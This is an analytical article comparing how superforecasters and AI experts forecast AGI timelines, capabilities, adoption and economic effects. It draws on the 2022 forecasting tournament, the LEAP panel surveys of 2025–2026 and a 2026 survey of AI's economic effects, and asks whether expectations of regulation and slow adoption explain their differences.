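One reason, given by two teams, was that researchers might never test their best system on *Montezuma's Revenge*, perhaps because they had moved on to other games. The official date could then be late, or never come, even if a system capable of passing all four tests already existed.

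### Why teammates disagreed

One team thought its members gave such different dates mainly because they were drawing on different periods of AI history. A few expected advanced AI within a decade because they were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others looked back over about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed.

The same team discussed a Metaculus forecast that put AGI at 2043. The team rejected that date as too early, even though the tournament's question was easier to satisfy. Its reason was technical: it thought Metaculus users had underestimated how hard it would be for one system to master several very different tasks.

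According to Hadshar's list, teams arguing for earlier dates pointed to recent progress, the possibility that larger models would keep improving, new technologies such as quantum computing, and other forecasters' early dates. The closest they came to a political argument was that a war might start an AI arms race. The list has no argument that governments would be unable or unwilling to slow AI down, which some teams might have made if experts gave earlier dates because they expected regulation, slow adoption and public resistance to delay AI less.

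### Regulation in the arguments about risk

Regulation was more prominent when participants discussed whether AI would kill large numbers of people. Hadshar lists it among the main arguments about whether humans would give advanced AI too much power. In one team, the optimists generally thought that regulation and control would develop if AI became a risk, but the pessimists didn't seem to think regulation was possible. Others argued that nobody would give an AI control over nuclear weapons, or that a human would always supervise it.

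Most of these arguments concern what people would do with advanced AI once they had it. Rules that governments introduce only after AI becomes dangerous may prevent a catastrophe, but they can't delay a system that already exists. A superforecaster could therefore have assigned extinction a low probability because they expected strong regulation, and still had no reason to choose an arrival date of 2060 over 2046.

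One participant imagined that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws that discouraged some research and restricted it to safer directions. Such laws might well delay advanced AI, but the participant mentioned them as a reason to expect less danger. Some people who expected limits on development may have mentioned them only in their answers to the risk questions, so the list of reasons for later dates may understate how common this expectation was.

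In Hadshar's summary of what teams said about timelines in the risk discussions, the main arguments against early AI are that larger models may not be enough, that attackers may exploit AI's weaknesses and that past forecasts were poor. This shorter list does not include deliberate slowdown.

Karger gave regulation a larger role in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He said that participants who worried less about AI were more confident that scaling laws, the regular improvements from using more computing power and data, would stop holding. He gave regulation and restrictions on the use of data as possible causes. If he is right, some of the scepticism about scaling that looks technical in Hadshar's list may have been partly about legal restrictions.

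But the quotations Hadshar gives under scaling are about missing breakthroughs and the limits of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and none mentions legislation. Karger was also describing the arguments about extinction and catastrophe, and he warned that researchers and their assistants had filtered millions of words to produce the summary. He was comparing people who were more and less worried about AI, which isn't the same as comparing experts with superforecasters, although superforecasters were less worried on average.

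### Who wrote the reasons

The teams were probably mixed when they wrote the published rationales. Superforecasters and experts worked separately in the second stage and together from the third stage on. Hadshar quotes only nine teams and doesn't identify any of them as a team of experts or superforecasters. If those nine teams included every participant, they would have had about 19 members each. Several rationales also describe sharp disagreements within the team. If the teams were mixed, the remark about legislation could have come from a superforecaster, an expert or both.

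The published list doesn't show how many people gave each reason, so a point that one person raised can take up one line, just like a point that most participants accepted. It also doesn't show how much each reason mattered. Suppose one forecaster thought regulation would delay AI by 15 years and another thought six months. Both could write that governments might slow AI down, and they would seem to agree in a summary.

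The prizes may also have affected what people wrote. A participant who wanted to persuade teammates could support a technical argument with benchmark results or the cost of chips, but had much less to cite for a guess about what legislators would do in 2040. Some participants may therefore have left such guesses out, even if the guesses influenced their dates. If Karger and colleagues are right that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, some of the reasons may be justifications found after participants had settled on a date.

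FRI could learn more from what individuals wrote in the first two stages, before superforecasters and experts worked together. Researchers could count how often members of each group mentioned legislation, public opposition or slow adoption when they explained their dates for advanced AI. They could then check whether people who mentioned these factors gave later dates than others in the same group.

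The published reasons are too coarse to show whether superforecasters cited regulation, slow adoption or public resistance more often than experts did. They are better evidence of how important these factors were in the discussion as a whole. FRI's summary of the main arguments includes many more about breakthroughs, generalisation and failed predictions than about governments. If the median was 2060 mainly because forecasters expected heavy regulation, that argument should have taken up more than one line.

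### Skilled forecasters who expected AI sooner

Samotsvety, a small group whose members had done very well in forecasting competitions, expected AGI much sooner than the tournament's superforecasters did. Hadshar reports that the group's January 2023 estimates were a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The superforecasters had given only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and about 21% by 2050.

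Samotsvety used a different definition. It counted AGI as arriving when someone developed a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts on various topics. This is harder in some ways than the tournament's two-hour Turing test, since the system has to match a stronger human who has expert help, but easier in others, because it doesn't have to play a video game or win Bostrom's agreement.

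Samotsvety made its forecast almost three months after the tournament closed and less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, which may have led its members to expect AGI sooner. But ChatGPT can't explain why Metaculus forecasters also expected AGI earlier than the superforecasters did. On the day the tournament closed, before ChatGPT's release, their median was 2028 for a weaker form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Hadshar judges the tournament's criteria to be harder than those for the weaker form and easier than those for the stronger one, so Metaculus users would probably have put advanced AI between those years, at least two decades before the superforecasters did.

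Skilled general forecasters didn't all settle on a date around 2060. Samotsvety's members may have expected less delay from regulation, slow adoption and public resistance than the tournament's superforecasters did, or they may have expected faster technical progress. Their probabilities alone don't show which.

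## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026: dates, barriers and reasons

The 2022 forecasts predate ChatGPT, and some came from only a handful of specialists. In LEAP, a newer and larger comparison, experts and superforecasters answer the same questions about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what might slow it down. Their dates for AGI have shown nothing close to the tournament's 14-year gap.

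### How the panel works

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public completed at least one of the first three surveys. FRI surveys them roughly once a month and plans to continue for at least three years, repeating some questions to see who has changed their mind.

| Wave | When | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Second half of 2025 | General AI progress, AI in science, adoption |
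| 4 | November to December 2025 | AI research and development |
| 5 to 7 | Between Waves 4 and 8 | Security and geopolitics, economic effects, robotics |
| 8 | April to May 2026 | AGI and AI's long-term impact |
| 9 | May to June 2026 | Major risks |

Each survey has five or six questions. For many of them, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. They also explain their answers in writing, and FRI awards prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Unlike the tournament's participants, panelists don't work in teams or debate each other, and they have to answer nearly every question. A group's median therefore doesn't depend on the few people who happened to receive a question, as it did in 2022.

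The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert, although FRI pays superforecasters half as much.

The experts who agreed to take part weren't typical of those whom FRI invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people on FRI's original lists, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results hardly changed.

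### Where the groups differed in 2025

Murphy and colleagues compared superforecasters with experts on forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. A randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, ignoring ties.

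There were 68 forecasts, so these percentages correspond to 47, 18 and 3. But many of the forecasts shared a question with others. For example, panelists forecast how many ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in each of two years, and gave three numbers for each year, which counted as six forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on all six, which make up a third of their 18 lower forecasts. The three forecasts on which they expected more progress all came from one question, about sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2040.

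Both of these questions are about adoption, but superforecasters and experts differ in opposite directions on them. The overall finding that superforecasters expected slightly less progress is therefore poor evidence about the effects of regulation, slow adoption and public resistance, since it would be different if FRI had asked about another industry.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the pattern continued in late 2025. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions in Wave 4, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

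### Dates for AGI in spring 2026

In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that the median forecast for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, experts saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The three-year difference between the groups is small compared with that 26-year range, and FRI didn't report in its summary of the wave whether the difference is statistically significant. The safest reading is that the two groups gave about the same date.

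Without that assumption, the experts' probabilities fall to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their 50% date between 2050 and 2065.

The system has to outperform top professionals at non-physical work, be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour and convince most panelists that it is AGI. A chip shortage could therefore delay the official date by making a capable system too expensive to run. A forecaster might also add a few years because they expect other panelists to resist calling the system AGI, a reason unrelated to technical difficulty, regulation or slow adoption.

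Wave 8 also included a question that avoids most of these complications. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. FRI asked when a model would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

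Experts expected the best model to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. Getting from there to eight hours takes a little more than one doubling. Superforecasters allowed between one and two years for this, and experts allowed between three and four. METR can test a model before any employer adopts it, so slow adoption has little direct effect on when models reach eight hours. Superforecasters seem to have expected faster technical progress than experts did, at least in software.

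### Expected impact since 2025

FRI also repeated a question from its first survey, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events as important as the rise of humans.

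Among people who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in the first survey and "technology of the century" in the second. Experts most often chose "technology of the century" both times.

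By spring 2026 the groups' probabilities were nearly identical. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, while superforecasters gave them 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

This milestone measures impact, so regulation and slow adoption should affect it more than they affect METR's test. If superforecasters still expected much stronger barriers than experts did, and the groups agreed about everything else, superforecasters should have expected noticeably less impact.

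### Lighter brakes or faster technology

Superforecasters may now give regulation, slow adoption and public resistance no more weight than experts do. Or they may still expect these barriers to cause more delay, but also expect the technology to improve faster, so the two differences roughly cancel out.

Suppose superforecasters think that developers could build AGI by 2040 but that barriers will delay it by seven years, while experts think that developers could build it by 2046 but that barriers will delay it by four. The superforecasters would then forecast AGI for 2047 and the experts for 2050, even though the superforecasters expect nearly twice as much delay from barriers.

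The forecasts of eight-hour software tasks give the second explanation some support, since superforecasters were two years ahead of experts on a question where regulation, slow adoption and public resistance could cause little delay. But software tasks are only a small part of the AGI definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a two-year difference on one test doesn't show how far apart the groups would be on the rest.

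In summer 2025, superforecasters were more cautious than experts about general AI capabilities in 2030. They gave FRI's "rapid progress" scenario a 14% chance, compared with the experts' 23%. They may have become more optimistic over the next nine months, as their answers about AI's impact suggest. Or they may be cautious mainly about machines that act in the physical world. The rapid scenario includes household robots and driverless cars that can go almost anywhere, whereas the AGI definition leaves out physical work.

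LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with 2047, because Wave 8 was the first wave to repeat a question, and that question was the one about impact. LEAP's superforecasters might also have given a date before 2050 if asked in 2022.

Regulation, slow adoption and public resistance can explain the gap in timelines only if superforecasters also expect faster technical progress than experts do. The groups' disagreement about technology would then matter at least as much as their disagreement about these barriers.

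### Questions about the brakes themselves

LEAP has asked about brakes directly in at least three surveys, although the answers don't always allow a comparison between the groups.

In Wave 2, FRI asked panelists to describe the main barriers to using AI more widely and sorted their answers into nine categories. In Wave 3, it asked them to predict what share of LEAP's experts would say, at the end of 2030, that each barrier had significantly slowed adoption.

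| Type of barrier | FRI's categories |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Restrictive regulations |
| Public resistance | Cultural resistance; a backlash against AI's effects on minds, relationships and the environment |
| Deployment friction | Difficulty of integrating AI into organisations; too few people with AI skills |
| Technical or mixed | Unreliable AI; high costs; poor data; too few uses |

When Murphy and colleagues compared superforecasters with experts, they averaged the answers about all nine barriers into one score. A forecaster who worried only about regulation could therefore get the same score as one who worried only about unreliable AI. To help show how much regulation explains the gap, a comparison would need to keep the answers about regulation separate.

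The wording is also a difficulty, because panelists had to predict whether a barrier would slow adoption relative to what people popularly expected in 2025. Someone who expected strict regulation, but thought everybody else already did too, could reasonably give a low number. The question also leaves out the use of AI to develop better AI, so even a large difference between the groups would mostly concern barriers to deployment.

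In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. If superforecasters named regulation more often than experts did, that would be the most direct evidence so far that brakes such as regulation help explain the gap between their timelines. FRI's summary of the wave mentions the question but gives no results for either group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in Wave 9 the median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The summary doesn't give the superforecasters' dates for those two probabilities.

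If superforecasters generally expected governments to be stricter, they should have given a higher number. That they didn't is the clearest evidence in LEAP against such a general expectation, but it covers only one kind of regulation. A government could leave releases alone and still limit training runs, or let companies release models but forbid hospitals to use them.

The equal probabilities also don't show how much delay each group expects. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count for the LEAP question because Anthropic had already released the models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later, and that the government lifted the order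 less than three weeks after issuing it. A forecaster who expected a three-week restriction and one who expected a five-year ban could both have answered 50%.

A restriction on release needn't delay a capability milestone either. During Wave 8, METR added a preview version of Mythos to its benchmark, and some panelists in Wave 9 mentioned that Anthropic had voluntarily held the model back. Outsiders can therefore measure what a model can do before the public can use it.

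Panelists who expected an early restriction thought that Anthropic's decision showed AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also cited powers the European Union would gain under its AI Act in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments would have less reason to act if companies restrained themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release. FRI doesn't say in its summary which of these arguments superforecasters preferred.

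Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with experts' 62%. Some panelists thought such events would lead governments to impose protective rules. If superforecasters shared that view, they might expect somewhat more regulation in the long run than experts do, even though the two groups agreed about restrictions by 2030.

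### Capability compared with adoption

If barriers to deployment explain why superforecasters and experts disagree, the two groups should differ more about adoption than about capability. LEAP has enough questions on both to check this roughly.

| Question | Type | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | Capability | 75% | Similar |
| Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Capability | 2030 | 2028 |
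| Share given to rapid progress by 2030 | Capability | 23% | 14% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | Adoption | 20% | 8% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2040 | Adoption | 25% | 45% |
| AI's share of US electricity use in 2030 | Resources | 7% | 6% |
| Capacity of very large data centres in 2030 | Resources | 92 GW | 86 GW |

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for it, while the public expected a score of only 50% in 2030. Experts and superforecasters also both gave about a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics.

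Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about driverless taxis. For 2027, experts expected them to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips and superforecasters expected 2%. But forecasts also varied a lot within each group. For 2030, the middle half of experts' forecasts ranged from 10% to 40%, and the middle half of superforecasters' from 3% to 25%.

The drug forecasts don't fit the view that regulation, slow adoption and public resistance explain the gap, though the mathematics and taxi forecasts together fit it well. FRI asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The groups gave similar forecasts for 2027 and 2030, but for 2040 superforecasters expected 45% and experts 25%. New drugs face some of the strictest regulation of any product, so if superforecasters expected regulation to hold AI back more than experts did, they should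 have given the lower figure.

A partial answer is that regulators test drugs in much the same way however researchers discovered them, so regulation mainly delays when AI's share of sales starts to rise. One panelist reasoned that AI had discovered about 9% of the drugs then entering trials and that approval takes about ten years, so slightly more than 9% of the drugs approved ten years later should be AI-discovered. A superforecaster could accept that delay and still expect a high share in 2040 if AI had become a standard research tool by 2030, because drugs that entered trials around then would be reaching the market.

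Panelists disagreed about how much a company had to rely on AI before a drug counted as AI-discovered. Those who forecast higher shares tended to use a broader definition, which may also explain some of the difference.

FRI also asked what share of US work hours people would do with help from generative AI. This question would be a good test because the answer depends on how employers and workers behave across the whole economy. The median expert expected 18% in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and the median member of the public expected 10%. When Murphy and colleagues describe where superforecasters and experts disagreed, they mention robotaxis, electricity, drugs and AI's impact on society, but not work hours. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two groups didn't differ much on this question.

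The two resource questions matter because local opposition to data centres and slow permits for power lines could hold back the development of AI as well as its use. Some panelists who forecast low electricity use gave permits as a reason. Superforecasters' forecasts of AI's electricity use were slightly lower than experts', but the groups' forecasts of data centre capacity for 2030 were statistically indistinguishable. Both groups expected capacity to more than double from its 2024 level of 36 gigawatts. These answers therefore give little evidence that superforecasters expect public resistance to seriously restrict developers' computing power.

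The adoption questions don't show a consistent difference between the groups. Superforecasters expected much less adoption than experts on one question, much more on another and probably a similar amount on a third. They also gave their low robotaxi forecasts in a 2025 survey and their early date for eight-hour tasks in a 2026 survey, so part of the contrast between adoption and capability may reflect a change of opinion between the two.

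### The disputed scenario question

The rapid progress scenario is the only question in the table on which superforecasters had clearly lower expectations of AI's capabilities than the experts did. It is therefore important for the comparison, but its wording makes the answers hard to interpret.

FRI described three possible versions of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can handle nearly all freelance software projects of up to five days and replace customer service teams. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields, from writing novels to running companies. FRI told panelists to consider only what AI could do, because regulation, social norms or slow integration might prevent people from using all its capabilities.

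Regulation, slow adoption and public resistance do not easily explain the difference between 14% and 23%, because superforecasters expected less progress even though the instructions told them to ignore barriers to deployment. They could still have been thinking of limits on development, since a law against large training runs would make the rapid scenario less likely, but doubts about technical progress are the simpler explanation.

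The dispute is about what the percentages mean. FRI asked what share of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Its paper originally reported the answer as the experts' probability that the rapid scenario would come true. The blogger titotal, who examined the question, credits another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, with first noticing the mistake.

A person's own probability of rapid progress can be very different from the probability they give to LEAP's panel choosing "rapid". In one of titotal's examples, a person sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and thinks the panelists would call progress rapid 90% of the time if it was, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then about 21% plus 15%, or 36%. FRI's actual question asked for a share of panelists rather than the probability of a majority. titotal suspected that many people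 had simply given their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster on the panel said that he had.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the wording in the paper and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. It defended the question itself, saying that researchers can check in 2030 what panelists chose, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. FRI also said that the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings.

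Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already very optimistic. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who doubted that even this would happen by 2030 had no suitable option, and the description might have led them to raise their other forecasts.

These problems affect the percentages more than the comparison, because both groups answered the same question. If superforecasters, who are used to studying a question's exact terms, read it literally and experts didn't, the comparison would be misleading, but that difference can't easily explain why the superforecasters' answer was lower. In titotal's example, a person who reads the question literally gives a higher number than their own probability of rapid progress, so a literal reading would have raised the superforecasters' answer.

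### One superforecaster's robotaxi forecast

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, has analysed its panelists' written reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained his forecasts for the driverless share of ride-hailing trips. His medians were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

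Mayland first checked the definitions and FRI's estimate that driverless cars had provided 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024. He then looked at how other technologies had spread, which usually happens slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. He thought robotaxis were near the start of the fast phase. Using figures from Waymo and an analysis by Goldman Sachs, he assumed their share of trips would double every year.

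Finally, he imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and asked why. It might be too low if regulators were relaxed and Tesla turned many of its existing cars into robotaxis at once, or too high if an accident caused a regulatory backlash.

The interviewer asked Mayland why his figure for 2027 was so far below the expert median of 7.3%. Mayland speculated that he gave more weight to regulatory and physical barriers. He said companies would have to expand from city to city and deal with new regulations each time. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly as capabilities improve but discharges into the world more slowly.

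Here a superforecaster gives the brakes explanation, though he is guessing what other people were thinking. Mayland mentioned physical barriers as well as regulation, and had earlier named the number of cars companies would have to build and the money they would need. He didn't say how much of the difference came from regulation and how much from physical barriers.

Regulation seems to have played a limited part in his calculation. Both forecasts continue the trend, since doubling 0.27% three times gives 2.2% and doubling it six times gives 17.3%. He seems to have treated regulation as a reason not to expect growth faster than the trend, rather than as a reason to expect slower growth. The share would have to triple every year to reach 7.3% in 2027.

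| | End of 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert median | 0.27% (estimate) | 7.3% | 20% |
| Mayland | 0.27% (estimate) | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| Superforecaster median | 0.27% (estimate) | 2% | 8% |

Mayland's forecast was close to other superforecasters' for 2027 but much closer to the experts' for 2030. If the share doubled every year, his forecasts would trail the experts' by about 21 months for 2027 but only two or three months for 2030. The delay he described was therefore mostly temporary. The median superforecaster expected growth to slow after 2027, so their 2030 forecast was less than half of his.

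A little regulation would be enough to produce that difference. Mayland pointed out that a single year without growth matters a lot when something is growing exponentially. If a serious accident stopped all expansion for one year and the share doubled in every other year, his 2030 forecast would fall from 17.3% to 8.6%, close to the superforecaster median. But superforecasters could have arrived at 8% for other reasons, such as doubts about whether the cars could cope with snow.

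Mayland's other forecast in the interview fits his comparison with a battery. He gave a 40% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, twice the median of either group, so he was more optimistic than most experts about a capability and less optimistic about deployment. A panel of people like him would give early dates for AI's abilities and later dates for its effects. But he is one person, and he disagreed with the typical superforecaster about mathematics too.

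### What panelists wrote about regulation

Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words explaining their forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues summarised these explanations by theme for each question, comparing people who gave high forecasts with people who gave low ones.

Panelists raised regulation mainly on questions where it could affect the answer. None of the themes for FrontierMath or the three progress scenarios is about regulation. On those questions, panelists wrote about computing power, training data, energy, robots and whether current methods would keep improving. For robotaxis, two of the seven themes are non-technical barriers: regulation, and resistance from the public and workers. Panelists with low forecasts expected rules to keep differing across the United States, and thought that drivers and unions would fight to protect jobs. The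 other five themes include the state of the technology, its cost, and the difficulty of driving in bad weather.

Some panelists cited regulation as a reason for faster adoption. They thought the Trump administration's dislike of regulation would help robotaxis, and that politicians of both parties wanted quicker drug approvals. Others thought disruption at the US drug regulator would slow approvals. So a forecaster who writes a lot about regulation doesn't necessarily expect it to cause much delay.

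Because Murphy and colleagues grouped the reasons by forecast rather than by type of forecaster, their summaries don't show whether superforecasters mentioned regulation more often than experts did. Superforecasters are probably overrepresented among the people who gave low forecasts for robotaxis, but plenty of experts gave low forecasts too.

FRI has the individual answers and could count how often each group mentions regulation. But about 47% of superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts', so superforecasters would probably mention regulation more often even if they thought it no more important than the experts did. To avoid a misleading count, researchers would need to compare explanations of similar length.

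## Economic and policy forecasts that hold AI capability fixed

Forecasters can disagree about AI's effects because they expect different technology, or because they expect the same technology to meet different obstacles. Conditional forecasts separate these two causes better than forecasters' written reasons do, because everyone has to assume the same AI capabilities.

Suppose an expert expects the US economy to grow by 4% a year in the late 2040s, and a superforecaster expects 2.5%. Both then forecast growth again, this time assuming that AI can do nearly all office work by 2030. If both now say 4%, they had disagreed only about how capable AI would become. If they still say 4% and 2.5%, they disagree about the economic effects of capable AI. The superforecaster may expect heavier regulation or slower adoption, but may also doubt that even unrestricted AI could raise growth that much.

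Conditional forecasts can also show whether superforecasters expect more regulation, slower adoption and stronger public resistance than experts do, but offset these in their unconditional forecasts by expecting faster technical progress. If so, they would forecast smaller effects than experts when both groups assume the same AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses a framework with three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. A forecast that holds capability fixed covers only the last two.

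### The 2026 survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of this kind between October 2025 and February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The paper combines the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the economists and AI experts contacted completed it, compared with 70% of the superforecasters. The paper reweights the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location, but not the AI experts' answers.

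Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, ranging from AI as a capable assistant to AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Like LEAP's similar scenarios, these described what AI could do rather than how widely people used it. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

Each respondent gave the probability of each scenario. They then forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, once based on their own expectations and again for each scenario.

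The groups differed only slightly about the scenarios. On average, superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45%, the moderate one 42% and the rapid one 13%. AI experts gave them 38%, 46% and 16%. Economists were close to the AI experts, while the public gave the rapid scenario 18%, the highest of any group. Each group was again asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so these figures may not be people's own probabilities.

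### Forecasts of growth and employment

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025–2029** | | | | |
| Own expectations | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| **2045–2049** | | | | |
| Own expectations | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Slow scenario | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
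| Moderate scenario | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth is far below the 15% that the 2022 tournament asked about. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario to the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973, when the US economy grew by about 4% a year.

For employment, the main measure was the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. Every group expected 61% or 62% in 2030, and between 59% and 61% in the rapid scenario. The forecasts for 2050 were lower:

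| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own expectations | 58% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| Rapid scenario | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

If superforecasters expected much heavier barriers to using AI than AI experts did, they should have expected fewer people to leave the workforce in the rapid scenario, but the two groups' forecasts were almost the same. Employment also depends on retirement, immigration and how many new jobs appear, so the groups could have made similar forecasts despite having different views about AI.

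### What remains of the gap

Superforecasters and AI experts did not agree more closely on growth when they assumed the same scenario. Their forecasts for the late 2040s differed by half a percentage point without an assumed scenario and by 1.3 points under the rapid scenario.

A rough calculation gives the same picture. If each group's median growth forecasts are weighted by its average scenario probabilities, the result is 3.7% for AI experts and 2.6% for superforecasters. If superforecasters kept their growth forecasts but adopted the AI experts' probabilities, their figure would rise by less than 0.1 of a point. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from what the groups expect within each scenario. (The AI experts' 3.7% is higher than the 3.0% they gave directly, partly because medians don't combine in the way averages do.)

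The difference in the rapid scenario could be due to chance, since 47 AI experts and 35 superforecasters answered and the 95% confidence intervals for their medians overlap (3.5% to 7% for AI experts and 2.8% to 5% for superforecasters). But the difference was larger when LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario was 6% among 126 AI experts and 3.4% among 54 superforecasters.

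These results seem to favour the view that superforecasters expect regulation, slow adoption and public resistance to hold back growth more than AI experts do, but the scenarios fix what AI can do only in 2030 and leave the next 20 years open. In the moderate scenario, an AI expert might assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2033, while a superforecaster assumes that this takes until 2045. Their growth forecasts for the late 2040s would then differ because they disagreed about capability.

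The forecasts for 2025–2029 avoid that problem, but they cover growth in the years before AI reaches the level described for the end of 2030, so firms and regulators would have had little time to speed up or slow down its use. Superforecasters and AI experts both forecast 3.7% growth for this period, but that agreement is weak evidence of how they expect institutions to respond over decades.

### Use of AI at work

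A better test is the share of US work hours that people do with help from generative AI, because it measures adoption directly. For 2030, the medians were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 11% | 15% |

Superforecasters expected less use of AI than AI experts did in every scenario, and the gap was wider in scenarios where AI was more capable. The AI experts' forecast was 15 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, while the superforecasters' was seven points higher. For 2050, AI experts forecast 60% in the rapid scenario and superforecasters forecast 33%. Regulation, slow adoption and public resistance would produce this pattern, since they limit how much people use new AI capabilities.

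This is the survey's best evidence that superforecasters expect slower deployment than AI experts do. The unconditional forecasts for 2030, 12% for AI experts and 10% for superforecasters, showed little sign of a disagreement.

Another possible explanation is that forecasters who expect AI to replace people give a lower figure than those who expect it to assist them, because an AI system that does a whole job alone doesn't help anyone work. The answers also don't show whether superforecasters were thinking of regulation, slow-moving firms or reluctant workers.

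In the rapid scenario, however, superforecasters expected AI to use 11% of US electricity in 2030, compared with the AI experts' 8.5%, and both groups expected 19.5% in 2050. Superforecasters evidently didn't think opposition to data centres or a shortage of power lines would keep AI's electricity use below what AI experts expected.

### Why respondents expected slow effects

Karger and colleagues used a language model to find the main themes in respondents' written reasons, checked the themes by hand, and then used a second model to count them. When economists explained why powerful AI might raise growth only modestly, they most often said it would spread slowly and unevenly. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to make the economy measurably more productive.

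Some economists attributed the delay to how national statistics measure productivity. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain staff and redesign its work, but the statistics don't count the new procedures as an asset. The firm therefore seems less productive at first, and the gains appear years later.

Economists also mentioned limited supplies of energy and chips, the time needed to build data centres, trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. Only some of these slow AI. An ageing population, for example, would slow economic growth even if every firm adopted AI immediately.

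Some economists mentioned regulation, but it was not a main theme in their reasoning about growth. One expected little change by 2030 because power plants and robots had to be built first and regulatory hurdles would cause further delay. The economists' case for slow effects rests more on the difficulty of deploying AI than on government restrictions.

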